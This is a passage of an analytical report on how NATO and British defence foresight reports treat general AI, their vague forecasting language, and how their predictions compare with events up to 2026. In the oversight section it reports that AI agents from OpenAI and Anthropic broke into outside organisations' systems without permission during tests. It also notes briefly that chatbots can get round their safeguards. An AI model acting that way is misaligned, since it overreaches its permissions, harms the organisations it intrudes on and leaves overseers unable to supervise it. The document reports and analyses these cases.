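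STT23 also contains the beginnings of the 2025 report's main theme. Reding and colleagues cite two opposing arguments, neither of which depends on general AI. One is that competition between the United States and China over AI could resemble the spread of nuclear weapons and shift the global balance of power. The other is that the competition, though fierce, does not create a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other.

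### The 2025 report

In *Macro Trends 2025–2045*, the NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) replaced its catalogue of technologies with six broad trends, including a revolution in biotechnology, declining public trust and a "race for AI and quantum superiority". The STO based these on surveys of its experts, two workshops in 2024, and a review, conducted partly with AI tools, of national strategies, foresight studies and think-tank reports. The report describes this method in about half a page, and *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the report as opaque, among other things.

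Experts now rated each trend as a whole, scoring its impact on NATO from 0 to 10 and estimating the year it would fully mature. AI shared a trend with quantum technology, so neither AI as a whole nor "Advanced AI" was rated separately any longer.

The one sentence on general AI is in the chapter on this race. The NATO Science & Technology Organization predicts that generative AI will transform how people do research, for example by improving data analysis. It then adds: "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed, its effects will be even more revolutionary." The chapter moves on to the indirect effects of AI and quantum technology on research, and then to energy and scarce metals. The sentence on general AI has no reference, and the main text does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence.

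The phrase "even more revolutionary" is striking because "revolutionary" was the top rating on the STO's 2023 scale. If the STO meant it, general AI would be among the most important possibilities in the report and would deserve at least a paragraph. The STO is much more precise about quantum computing. It cites experts who expect reliable quantum computers by 2029, and projections that quantum technologies will be worth trillions of dollars by 2035.

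In public debate, a "race" in AI often means a race to build general AI first. The STO's race has no such finishing line. The NATO Science & Technology Organization compares the United States and China on what goes into AI and on the research that comes out:

- The United States spent $806 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2021, and China spent $668 billion.
- The United States has 60 per cent of the top AI institutions.
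- China overtook it between 2019 and 2023 in highly cited papers in five areas of AI research where the United States had led.

None of these figures measures what either country's best systems can do, so a country could lead on all of them and still reach general AI second.

The STO also predicts that finding, training and keeping skilled people will be a crucial problem in the long term. In manufacturing, it expects automation to displace many low-skilled workers and increase demand for highly skilled ones. Like SFA23's workforce forecast, both predictions fit a world without general AI. If general AI did arrive, a country's supply of chips and electricity might matter more than its supply of doctoral graduates.

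Large language models had become famous since the previous edition, but this edition does not discuss whether they might develop into general AI, or mention that anyone had connected the two. They appear mainly in the chapter on public trust, as a cheap source of persuasive propaganda. The NATO Science & Technology Organization reports that chatbots can get round the safeguards meant to stop them producing dangerous information. It thinks live conversations with AI will almost certainly influence people's behaviour and decisions, and notes that nobody has a way to measure this. It also wants language models to help find harmful material online.

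The STO's view of AI's limits changed more. In 2023 it stressed brittleness, but it later stressed shortages of good data, energy, skilled people, and metals such as gallium and germanium. These newer concerns suggest that it expects AI to work and to spread. It still warns of biased algorithms, hidden backdoors, and the danger that commanders who rely too much on AI will escalate a conflict by accident. The STO notes that allied forces require a human "in the loop" for decisions partly because the technology is still imperfect.

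The NATO Science & Technology Organization (STO) gives synthetic biology, the redesign of living organisms, a greater historical role than AI. It predicts that synthetic biology will drive the next revolutionary period in technology, and attributes the same view to STT23. It also warns that synthetic bioweapons could in time become as harmful as nuclear weapons. The biotechnology chapter explains that AI tools and gene editing might together produce new germs that resist existing treatments. The STO says general AI would have even more revolutionary effects than generative AI, but doesn't give a comparable explanation of how.

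The 2025 report treats general AI only slightly differently from STT23. The subject has moved from a technical appendix to a chapter for senior leaders, and the STO now says that general AI would matter a great deal. But the report no longer includes the two suggested routes to general AI or the card that invited planners to imagine it. The STO may say more about general AI in a second, classified volume, which recommends technologies for future warfighting.

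## What does Britain's Global Strategic Trends say about general AI?

DCDC's analysts had more room for general AI than NATO's, because GST 7 looks at least ten years further ahead. But they never name general AI in the chapters where AI matters most. They come closest on page 398, where they call AI that can write or develop itself "not an implausible development", and the first consequence they expect from it is a revolution in computer games.

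### Six drivers and 22 trends

DCDC divided the world into nine regions and five shared spaces (the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace), then looked for patterns across all of them. The team consulted more than 10,000 people and drew on more than 60 research papers. It also had approval to try out large language models and always cross-checked their results, so the analysts had some first-hand knowledge of the technology.

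Global Strategic Trends identifies six drivers of change: competition between powers, demography, climate and the environment, technology and connectivity, the transformation of economies and energy systems, and inequality with the strain it puts on governments. In its 48-page summary of the report, the UK Ministry of Defence lists the 22 trends under these drivers in one sentence each. One of the technology trends is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". The others are that digital connectivity and the value of data will grow, and that companies and states will compete harder for a technological edge.

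DCDC describes the technology driver mostly in terms of quantity, with more sensors, more data, more storage and processing power, and faster connections. Better analysis of this data will then let people use automation and AI in more places. None of this requires AI to become more intelligent. "Dependent" describes how much people rely on AI, not what it can do. Modern societies depend on electricity, and a country could depend on thousands of narrow programs in the same way. The trend could come true with or without general AI, so it gives planners no reason to prepare for one world over the other.

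The analysts also say that a race "to dominate the future digital order" has already started. Like the STO's race for AI and quantum superiority, it is not specifically a race to reach general AI.

The report could still have included general AI as an uncertainty. DCDC charted the 22 trends by their impact on global security and their uncertainty, and advised readers to pay attention to the outliers. General AI would surely be an outlier on such a chart, but the chart includes only the 22 trends.

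The UK Ministry of Defence also sets out several "big questions" that its analysis leaves open. Its technology questions are whether Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) will remain relevant, and how far the physical and virtual worlds will blur. It thinks how people adapt may matter more, including whether they begin to think and behave differently. It does not ask whether machines will come to think as well as people. Its questions about world politics are much more direct, such as whether China will surpass the United States and what will become of democracy.

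### The technology chapter

The chapter on information and technology is 23 pages long, and about four of them cover AI. The terms "general AI", "AGI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in its text. They are also absent from the executive summary, the chapters on the drivers and the future world order, and the conflict chapter's discussion of who fights, why, and with what new weapons. One footnote cites a 2021 magazine article headlined "AI is learning how to create itself", which has the letters "agi" in its web address.

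A planner would look for general AI in these chapters, though a regional chapter or a classified follow-up paper could still mention it.

These passages come nearest to the subject, or depend most on how capable AI becomes:

| Page | What DCDC expects | How sure, and by when | Effects it foresees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 | Brain-like chips bring "revolutionary advances" in AI | Could happen by 2055 | Quick, personalised medical diagnoses |
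| 396 | "Self-developing" AI with skills in reasoning and interpretation | An example of current progress; no date | Benefits across society and the economy, but regulation falls behind |
| 397 | AI surpasses people on image-based tasks | Likely by 2030 | None given |
| 398 | AI that writes or develops itself | "Not an implausible development" in the longer term | New kinds of computer game, changes in human behaviour, jobs in virtual worlds |
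| 406 | Machines do much of the mechanical and mathematical work | Will happen; no date | People concentrate on creative and strategic decisions |
| 412 | Machines take on advanced decision-making | Assumed; no date | People come to see machines as partners |
| 427 | AI helps a cyberattack do damage "of existential proportions" | Could happen; no date | Physical, economic and other damage |

Self-developing AI is the most important item here. A program that could improve itself, reason and interpret might lead to general AI, or might already count as it. DCDC gives this idea a paragraph, which is a little better than the half line the STO gave a similar idea in STT23. But the paragraph also covers games designed around each player, holidays in virtual space, and devices that read brain signals. Such devices might let an algorithm interpret people's thoughts before they were conscious of them,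 an astonishing ability but only a single skill. The analysts don't consider what else a self-improving program could do, such as design weapons or run a ministry.

Global Strategic Trends also seems inconsistent about whether self-developing AI exists yet. Page 396 uses it as an example of how AI is outpacing the rules that govern it, but page 398 describes it as a longer-term possibility. A generous reader could say these passages describe general AI without naming it, but on a strict reading they don't, because none of the effects that DCDC lists requires a machine with broad abilities.

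In a footnote, DCDC supports its forecast about image-based tasks with a July 2023 news article whose headline reports that GPT-3, an early large language model, had matched college undergraduates at reasoning. This is an odd source for a prediction about a narrow skill, because reasoning is a broad one and much more central to general AI than recognising pictures.

Global Strategic Trends also misses a chance to discuss general AI when it covers brain-like chips. In STT23, Reding and colleagues thought these chips might put both NATO and its adversaries on a path to general AI. DCDC expects just as much of the hardware, calling the likely advances revolutionary, but the example it gives of their effects is faster diagnosis.

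Much of the evidence in the report's four pages on AI was already old when it came out in September 2024. Of the 24 footnotes in those pages, 19 cite only work from before the release of ChatGPT. The most recent reference is from October 2023, whereas the energy pages that follow cite figures from April 2024. Global Strategic Trends mentions ChatGPT and Google's rival Bard as tools for finding information, writing reports and doing business. It suggests that programs like these may be helping to break down language barriers between societies by 2055.

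DCDC is more specific about other unproven technologies. It considers early commercial fusion power possible by 2035–40, but says fusion may still supply only a small percentage of the world's energy in 2055. That estimate includes a date and a size, so readers can dispute it in a way they can't dispute the description of general AI as "not an implausible development".

### Work

DCDC expects AI to displace people. Generative AI may raise productivity while reducing the need for employees, and rapid automation may cause large-scale unemployment in some sectors and instability in some countries. The analysts think the pace of change will be critical and governments will have to manage it. They don't specify what kind of AI would cause the unemployment.

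On page 406, Global Strategic Trends describes the jobs that remain as ones in which machines handle much of the mechanical and mathematical workload while people make the creative and strategic decisions. It cites a McKinsey paper from 2018, when this was a common view of how people and machines would share work. General AI would change this division because it could also do much of the creative and strategic work. Strategic decisions are presumably also the ones the Ministry of Defence cares about most.

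The division looks doubtful even without general AI. Nine pages earlier, DCDC describes generative AI composing media, producing digital clones of dead actors and perhaps revolutionising marketing, all of which is creative work.

Global Strategic Trends is more ambitious about human-machine teaming, the defence term for people and machines working together on a task. It forecasts that machines will take on "advanced decision-making roles", and that people and machines will learn to anticipate each other's decisions. Its examples range from driving aids to assistants in operating theatres. These machines may work very well with people, but each does only one job. The discussion of teaming does not cover a team in which the machine is more capable than the people at almost everything.

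### Power

In its chapter on the future world order, DCDC names AI, robotics, quantum computing and bioengineering as areas at the forefront of the race for technological leadership. It claims that if China became the world's technological leader, American diplomatic and military power would probably not be enough to keep the United States dominant in Asia or globally. A lead in general AI could be the most decisive technological lead, but DCDC's evidence concerns patents, research spending and a projected 300 per cent rise in the number of Chinese graduates by 2030.

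DCDC expects influence to depend increasingly on data, knowledge and skills, and calls brain drain one of the greatest challenges any country or organisation will face. It praises Australia, Sweden, Norway and Canada for holding on to their talent. Like NATO's forecasts of skill shortages, this account of power fits a world without general AI, and DCDC doesn't state that assumption either.

DCDC says more about companies, and this part of its analysis would carry over best to a world with general AI. It expects commercial firms to keep leading the development of disruptive technologies, which would give them an advantage over most states and perhaps the power to set the rules. American technology giants could grow strong enough to rival their own government, and some firms might run "virtual" company towns, supplying services that citizens now get from the state. DCDC doesn't ask who would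 own the first general AI, but a planner could reasonably conclude from this analysis that a company would.

### War and control

DCDC expects AI to make several "weapons of mass effect" more dangerous. The term covers nuclear weapons and others whose effects could be similarly widespread. AI combined with biotechnology could allow both immense destruction and attacks tailored to one person. AI-enabled cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles and space-based energy weapons may together make it possible to attack anyone anywhere in the world.

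DCDC's warning about "existential proportions" resembles ACT's warning about "existential damage to societies", but it is easier to interpret because DCDC names the weapon, which is a cyberattack. A human launches the attack, and AI widens what it can do. The AI would only need to be very good at breaking into computer networks.

DCDC warns that AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology are lowering the barriers to making biological weapons, but says the more sophisticated pathogens will probably remain within reach of only the most technologically capable actors. This forecast depends on expertise staying scarce. A general AI that worked as a competent biologist for anyone who asked could make expertise much less scarce, though the user would still need a laboratory and materials.

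DCDC also briefly discusses disruptive shocks. General AI might have appeared there, as it might have among ACT's 29 shocks, but the discussion has only one sentence on AI. DCDC writes that AI could be a major driver of growth but that advances in it "could result in new disruptive shocks", and doesn't describe any. The neighbouring examples are more concrete: a collapse of China's property sector, a financial system made fragile by digital currencies, and another pandemic.

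DCDC's worries about control are careless design, malicious use and slow regulation. In one example from the COVID-19 pandemic, programs that sorted patients by chest X-ray rated people scanned lying down as more seriously ill than people scanned standing up, because the severe cases in the training data had come from patients who were lying down. DCDC also expects that drivers of automated lorries may have to pass a test showing they can still take over if the system fails. These are sensible concerns about systems that make mistakes, but the technology chapter does not consider a system that is more capable than its supervisors or one that works against them.

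### The five scenarios

DCDC's five scenarios, which it also calls pathways, are fictional but meant to be plausible. Each is one page long and includes a short story, some analysis, and a list of "watchpoints and indicators" that would suggest the world was heading that way. None of the five pages mentions AI, so the scenarios don't cover whether general AI exists, who controls it, or how it affects the world order.

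| Scenario | What happens | Nearest reference to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation | Climate disruption, organised crime, a lethal pandemic and failures in space push states to cooperate | A global agreement on regulating technology |
| The current system endures in a multipolar world | A resurgent United States and its partners preserve today's institutions | A general desire to share technology |
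| Changing spheres of influence | China leads a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new world order | China takes the lead in setting technology standards |
| Competition and decoupling leads to conflict and a deglobalised world | Trade wars and rivalry end in a devastating regional war | New weapons of mass effect spread |
| Incremental instability leads to a new networked order | Many small crises weaken states, and companies, cities and criminal groups fill the gap | Companies take the lead in regulating technology |

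The omission is most surprising in the first scenario. DCDC designed it to show what could frighten the world into cooperating, and its list of threats covers climate change, crime, disease, weapons and the loss of satellites. DCDC could have added general AI to that list without changing the plot. It could also have included general AI in the third scenario, as the reason China pulls ahead, or in the fifth, where companies have taken over much of what governments used to do, without changing how either scenario ends.

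The 41 watchpoints across the five scenarios matter in practice because planners can monitor them. They include the number of students who choose universities in democratic countries, the standing of the dollar against the renminbi, and whether the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation turns into a military alliance. Three concern regulating technology or setting standards for it, and none measures what AI can do. A company could therefore build general AI without any of the watchpoints changing, at least until other countries reacted.

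The scenarios grew out of a model called the "four future worlds", which DCDC developed for the sixth edition and which is different from ACT's Four Worlds. The model has two variables, which are whether the main actors cooperate or compete, and whether states hold most of the power or share it with companies, cities and other groups. The four combinations are multilateralism, multipolarity, a network of actors, and fragmentation. Each of the five newer scenarios is a route from the present to one of these worlds.

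ACT's model includes technology as a source of disruption, but DCDC's doesn't treat it as a separate factor. In DCDC's model, technology matters only if it changes who holds power or how those who hold it relate to each other. General AI might well do both, so it could fit the model. But nothing in the model would lead an analyst to consider it, whereas the Government Office for Science built scenarios around AI.

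### Looking back at earlier editions, and changes since 2024

DCDC uses earlier editions to show how quickly assumptions become outdated. When it published the first in 2003, Russia was a partner of NATO, terrorism seemed the main threat, and mobile phones were basic. When the sixth came out in 2018, many people believed that the world economy was too interconnected for states to risk a major war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than four years later. DCDC counts "disruption as a result of technology advances" among the shocks since 2018, but doesn't say which advances it means. It could easily have added a similar warning about AI, since ChatGPT surprised much of the world between the sixth edition and the next.

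The UK Ministry of Defence has changed the report's web page twice since publication, according to the log on a later copy of the page. The entry for 18 September 2025 reads "FOE 35 removed", which probably refers to an older companion study of the operating environment in 2035. On 18 March 2026 the ministry added a link to material on future operating environments. At some point it also changed its description of the scenarios from "hypothetical" to "illustrative" pathways into a future world order. None of these changes concerns AI, and the log lists no revision to the text of the report.

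## When do the reports expect general AI, how sure are they, and how has that held up?

In their public texts, none of the three teams gives a date for general AI or a probability that it will arrive.

| Report | Looks ahead to | Names general AI? | Date | Probability | Strongest wording about general AI, or the nearest thing to it | Strongest verb about AI of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
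| SFA23 (ACT) | 2043 | No | None | None | None | "Will" |
| STT23 (STO) | 2043 | Yes, in the AI appendix | None | None | "Has been achieved", on a discussion card | "Will" |
| GST 7 (DCDC) | 2055 | Not in the chapters where AI matters most | None | None | "Not an implausible development", about self-developing AI | "Will" |

The last column shows that the teams make some predictions without hedging. They become vague or silent only when they approach the subject of general AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation writes that AI "will confer prime advantage" on countries that build it into their weapons. All 22 of DCDC's trends contain the word "will", including the one about dependence on AI.

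In the conditional sentence in its 2025 report, the STO takes a view on how much general AI would matter but not on whether it will come.

### What the words commit an author to

A forecast that something "will" happen by 2043 is wrong if it hasn't happened by then. "Likely" means a better than even chance, so one miss doesn't refute the forecast, though a long run of misses on such forecasts would show that the odds were overstated. "May" and "could" mean only that something is possible, so no outcome can prove the forecast wrong. Some writers use "may" for slightly better odds than "could", but readers can't count on that.

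British intelligence analysts have an official answer to this problem. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office, issues a "probability yardstick" that assigns a range of numbers to each approved term:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
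| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The gaps in the scale keep neighbouring terms distinct. The scale does not include "will", "may" or "could", so an analyst has to decide what these words mean before using them.

Foresight teams don't have to use the yardstick, and these three don't offer one of their own. *GST 7* doesn't explain what "likely" means in its methodology chapter or glossary. ACT's methodology section defines the research's subject and starting point, but not its terms for likelihood. ACT calls the rise of networked groups outside state control "highly certain", which sounds stronger than "likely" and weaker than "certain" but could mean almost anything above 80 per cent.

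Of the three, Reding and colleagues use the most numbers, but none of their ratings is a probability. Their second volume nevertheless opens with a quotation from the physicist Dennis Gabor, who wrote that rational thinking about the future can only "map out the probability space".

Without definitions, the verbs drift. DCDC makes the same claim about the benefits of AI three times in GST 7, with three levels of confidence:

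- In the executive summary, AI "could bring significant benefits" in many areas.
- On the first page of the technology chapter, advances in AI "will bring benefits".
- Five pages later, they "are expected to bring significant benefits".

The executive summary is also more tentative about regulation than the section on AI. It warns that rules "may struggle to keep pace" with AI, while the section states as fact that AI is already developing faster than the rules. People who read only the summary will be less sure of both points than people who read the section, and neither group will know which version DCDC believes.

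The drift affects the main findings too. On its website, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the report's trends as "likely to shape the coming decades", which means 55 to 75 per cent on the yardstick, but the report itself uses "will" for every trend. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a trend could continue without shaping very much. In the executive summary, DCDC writes that competition "will continue" and that the balance of power "will almost certainly change". If "almost certainly" means at least 95 per cent, plain "will" must mean more than that, a level of confidence that hardly anyone could justify about 2055.

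DCDC comes closest to a proper forecast about AI with its claim about image-based tasks, which has a date (2030) and a term from the yardstick ("likely"). But DCDC doesn't say which tasks it means or how to measure them, so the claim has no test. Another claim, that the number of devices running AI on their own chips "could triple by 2030", has a date and an amount, but "could" means the claim wouldn't be wrong even if the number didn't triple.

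### One sentence, rewritten

DCDC says that AI able to write or develop itself is, in the longer term, "not an implausible development". "The longer term" could mean 2035 or 2055. "Not implausible" rules out only the lowest probabilities on the yardstick, so one careful reader might take it to mean 10 per cent and another 60 per cent.

Here is a version that a planner could use: "There is a 40 per cent chance that, by the end of 2035, an AI system will design, train and test a successor that beats it on agreed tests, with no person writing code or choosing experiments." (The 40 per cent is made up for the example, as are the sums of money below.)

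Suppose the Ministry of Defence is buying a system to protect its networks until 2045. It can buy a standard design, or pay £60 million more for a flexible design that lets engineers replace its software within days. If self-developing AI arrives by 2035, attackers' tools will improve so quickly that the ministry will have to scrap the standard design early, at a cost of £300 million that the flexible design would avoid. If the chance of self-developing AI by 2035 is 40 per cent, the expected loss from the standard design is 0.4 × £300 million, or £120 million. That is twice the extra price of the flexible design, so the ministry should pay for flexibility.

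The break-even probability is £60 million divided by £300 million, or 20 per cent. The planner only needs to know whether the true probability is above 20 per cent, not whether it is 35 or 55. DCDC's original wording is too vague to settle even that, because it could fairly be read as 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

Because the forecast has a date and a test, a planner can also look each year for signs that AI is doing more of the work of building AI, adjust the figure, and reopen the decision if the figure falls below 20 per cent. In 2036 anyone can check what happened. If DCDC published 50 such forecasts, it could eventually see whether events it called 40 per cent likely happened about 40 per cent of the time.

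DCDC could object, with some reason, that nobody knows the right number and a figure would look more scientific than it is. A range would answer most of this objection. "Between 25 and 60 per cent" would show that the estimate is very uncertain and still justify the flexible design.

At least one paper on future warfare, *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024), gives its author's own forecasts so that readers will compare them with theirs. Where possible, it instead uses the judgement of crowds and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at forecasting. It cites crowd forecasts that weak general AI would arrive in 2027, and that a system better than people at all cognitive tasks would follow 21 months later, before the end of 2029. These dates may well be wrong, but they are specific enough for planners to dispute.

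### The horizons and the forecasts

Experts had been publishing dates for years before these reports came out. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2047, four years after NATO's horizon and eight years before Britain's. In the next survey, the year was 2042, which is within both horizons.

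Judging all three teams by these figures would be unfair. When the STO launched STT23 in March 2023, the most recent AI Impacts survey, from 2022, gave a year of about 2060, far beyond 2043. ACT closed its research in November 2023, before the 2047 figure came out. DCDC has less of an excuse, because AI Impacts published that figure in January 2024, eight months before GST 7 appeared, and it fell well within the period GST 7 covers.

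Even the older estimate, a 50 per cent chance by 2060, gave NATO's analysts no good reason to ignore the subject. The chance by 2043 would presumably still be well above zero, and ACT had deliberately set out to study risks. If the chance reaches 50 per cent by 2047 instead, it can't be much below that by 2043 unless the experts expected nearly all the progress to come in the last four years.

Two more recent sources use different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, put the question to a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, listed two questions on general AI in July 2026.

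| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, next survey | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
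| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" that passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "first general AI system" that passes harder tests | October 2032 |

Much of the 22-year spread comes from differences in what people were asked. The easier Metaculus question requires one system that can pass as human in conversation, do well in a school maths exam and master an old video game, among other things. The harder one includes assembling a model car, which tests robotics as much as intellect. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard, since a machine that beat the best lawyers, accountants and programmers but not the best novelists would fail.

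RAND Europe (2025) uses a less demanding definition, AI that matches or exceeds people at "most economically useful cognitive work" rather than all of it. Of these definitions, it is the closest to what general AI usually means, but none of the dates in the table is for exactly that. A system that does most intellectual work should arrive earlier than one that does all of it, so the dates from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute are probably late for a defence planner's purposes.

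Wording affects the forecasts even within a single survey. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task, and also when they would be able to do every occupation. The even-odds year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. That gap is a reason for some caution about quoting 2047 as the experts' view.

Definitions can also change when a report repeats them. *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* describes weak general AI as performing at the 75th percentile of human capabilities. That seems to come from the easier Metaculus question, which requires a 75th percentile score only in the maths exam. The forecast date for that question has moved later, from 2027 in the 2024 paper to August 2028 as of July 2026, even though AI improved a great deal in between. The question depends on one system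 passing every test, so it can stay open long after most people have lost interest in the tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median estimate of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree that general AI exists before 2100. Their median year of 2050 assumes that this happens. Their overall chance of general AI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), though multiplying two medians gives only a rough guide. The year when that chance reaches 50 per cent is later than 2050 and could be later than 2055. The institute has since warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

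The most cautious group in the table, using one of the most demanding definitions, puts the chance of general AI within Britain's horizon at about 40 per cent or higher. The yardstick's term for that is a "realistic possibility". DCDC could have used that term in GST 7 without predicting that general AI would arrive.

### Companies in the lead

The three reports make many other claims about AI, and some of them are specific enough to compare with what happened in 2025 and 2026.

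The claim by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) that private companies lead in new technology has held up best. ACT wrote that the gap between what companies and states could do would "likely increase further". In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, up 77 per cent on the year before, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. For comparison, *GST 7* puts the American defence budget for 2023 at $905.5 billion and China's official one at $219.5 billion. Not all of the companies' spending is for AI, but no ministry of defence has a comparable sum to spend on computing.

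ACT also expected democracies to offer companies incentives and leave them largely free. In September 2026 the US government and six technology companies signed an accord that is very close to this. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and that President Trump described it as a way for the firms to police themselves.

DCDC went further than ACT and suggested that the interests of commercial firms could increasingly determine how states get critical security services. It was referring to space and communications, where it said conflicts of interest had already appeared. It is too early to say whether the same will happen with AI. A serious wartime dispute between a government and its AI supplier would test this.

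### Oversight

ACT warned that fast, opaque and poorly supervised systems could set off a crisis before anyone was able to intervene. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions on their own) had got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. The companies established what had happened only afterwards, and some of the breaches by Anthropic's agents were about three months old when the company disclosed them.

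This supports the part of ACT's warning about people failing to supervise automated systems, and it came long before 2043. The rest of the warning remains untested, since the agents were not military systems and no state mistook their actions for an attack by another state.

In the OpenAI case, the company that had been attacked announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. During those four days, the public did not know who was behind the attack. If the target had been a defence network during a tense week, and software had been responsible for identifying the attacker, ACT's scenario would have seemed much less theoretical.

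ACT's explanation was less accurate than its warning. Its analysts imagined systems that did what their designers intended, but too quickly or in confusing conditions. The agents of 2026 took actions nobody had asked for. Requiring an officer to approve each decision helps with the problem ACT's analysts imagined, but it helps much less when a system takes steps its operators don't know about, because the officer never receives a request to approve.

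### Weaker actors

ACT expected AI to spread to weaker actors but critical technologies to stay with a few nations. Both tendencies were visible by the autumn of 2026.

Companies now publish powerful "open-weight" models, which anybody with suitable hardware can download and run. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its newest one scored 46.3 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, available only through its maker, scored 58, so downloadable models are behind the leaders but not hopelessly behind. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI had restricted the full hacking abilities of its latest model to a small group of testers. Weaker actors can get good models cheaply, but not, at least so far, the most dangerous capabilities of the best ones.

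None of this shows what a militia or a poor state has gained. A group that downloads a model still needs hardware, people and a plan, and benchmark scores don't measure any of these. ACT's prediction is about the balance between strong and weak over 20 years, and it is too early to say which way AI has moved that balance.

### Pace

ACT expected the pace of technological change to "continue unabated". This was right, but it was a safe prediction. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, offers a more exact measure. It records how long tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time.

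GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month that NATO launched STT23, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. A preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is an increase of more than 250 times in three years. METR cautions that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a model that can do long programming jobs may still be poor at running a headquarters. Even so, STT23 would not have prepared a reader in 2023 for an increase this large.

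DCDC's timing on self-developing AI was at least partly too slow. In September 2024 it placed AI that writes its own code in "the longer term", but AI was writing much of its own code within two years. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, though this is the company's own figure about its own product. Writing code is also not the same as deciding what to build, and AI does not yet develop itself without people. OpenAI claims that its AI can now do research tasks lasting a few days, but says that people still set its research priorities.

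DCDC's forecast about image-based tasks may already have been out of date when it was published. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2015 that their program made fewer mistakes than a person on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs. If DCDC meant tasks like that one, its forecast for 2030 had been met nine years before it was made, but if it meant everything a person can do with a picture, such as noticing that a parked lorry is in an odd place, the forecast is still open. Both readings are reasonable, so people are likely to disagree in 2030 about whether the forecast came true.

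The STO's forecasts are the hardest to assess because "Advanced AI" is too broad a category to check. Reding and colleagues also suggested that an AI winter could begin in five to ten years, which is easier to test. That period has not ended, whether they were counting from 2020 or 2023, but spending grew in 2026 and funders have shown little sign of pulling out.

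## How do the reports' methods affect the place given to general AI?

ACT, the STO and DCDC used different methods, but none of them gave general AI a date or a probability. This might be because they extended trends, sorted futures by two variables, involved many nations, and treated AI as one technology among several. Or the analysts may have thought general AI too remote to mention, or never considered it, in which case they would have left it out whatever their method. Drafts, reviewers' comments or workshop minutes could settle the question, but the finished reports contain none of these, so any explanation is an inference.

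The reports don't share all four features, which helps to narrow the possibilities:

| Feature | SFA23 | STT23 | GST 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends observed trends | Yes | Yes, with an expert survey | Yes |
| Sorts futures by two variables | Yes | No | Yes, behind its five scenarios |
| Involves many nations | Yes | Yes | Some, but one British ministry decided the text |
| Groups AI with other technologies | Yes, in one chapter | AI has its own appendix, on a shared template | Yes, in one chapter |
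| Names general AI | No | Yes, in the AI appendix | Not in the chapters where AI matters most |

Three reports are too few to prove that any feature kept general AI out, but they can cast doubt on some explanations.

### Extending trends

All three teams start from what they can already see. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the 22 trends in GST 7 as ones "that can be observed today". Reding and colleagues cover only areas of technology that they expect to mature over 20 years. A team using this filter could leave out general AI because it doubted the technology would mature by 2043, and readers would not learn of the doubt. General AI is also hard to place on the readiness scale, because the lowest level requires somebody to have observed a technology's basic principles, and researchers disagree about whether anyone knows those of general AI.

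But machines' rising scores on language and image tests were also a trend, and ACT printed a chart of them. Extending that trend for 20 years would have raised the question of whether machines might match people at most intellectual work, though the answer could still have been no. The teams mostly projected how widely people would use AI and said much less about how capable it would become.

ACT's full list of 170 trends would show whether ACT missed growing AI capability in its scanning or dropped it when selecting the most relevant trends. The published chart shows the trends ACT kept.

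There is better evidence that recent events steer the analysis. Jordán (2026), in *Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO’s Strategic Foresight Analyses (2013–2023)*, sorted the content of the 2013, 2017 and 2023 editions into 84 categories. One category is "grey zone" conflict, meaning hostile acts short of open war. He found no mention of it in the 2013 edition. The 2017 edition, written after Russia's annexation of Crimea, has 12 per cent of the mentions, and the 2023 edition has the other 88 per cent. Economic interdependence and soft power, which earlier editions had treated as causes of change, were absent by 2023.

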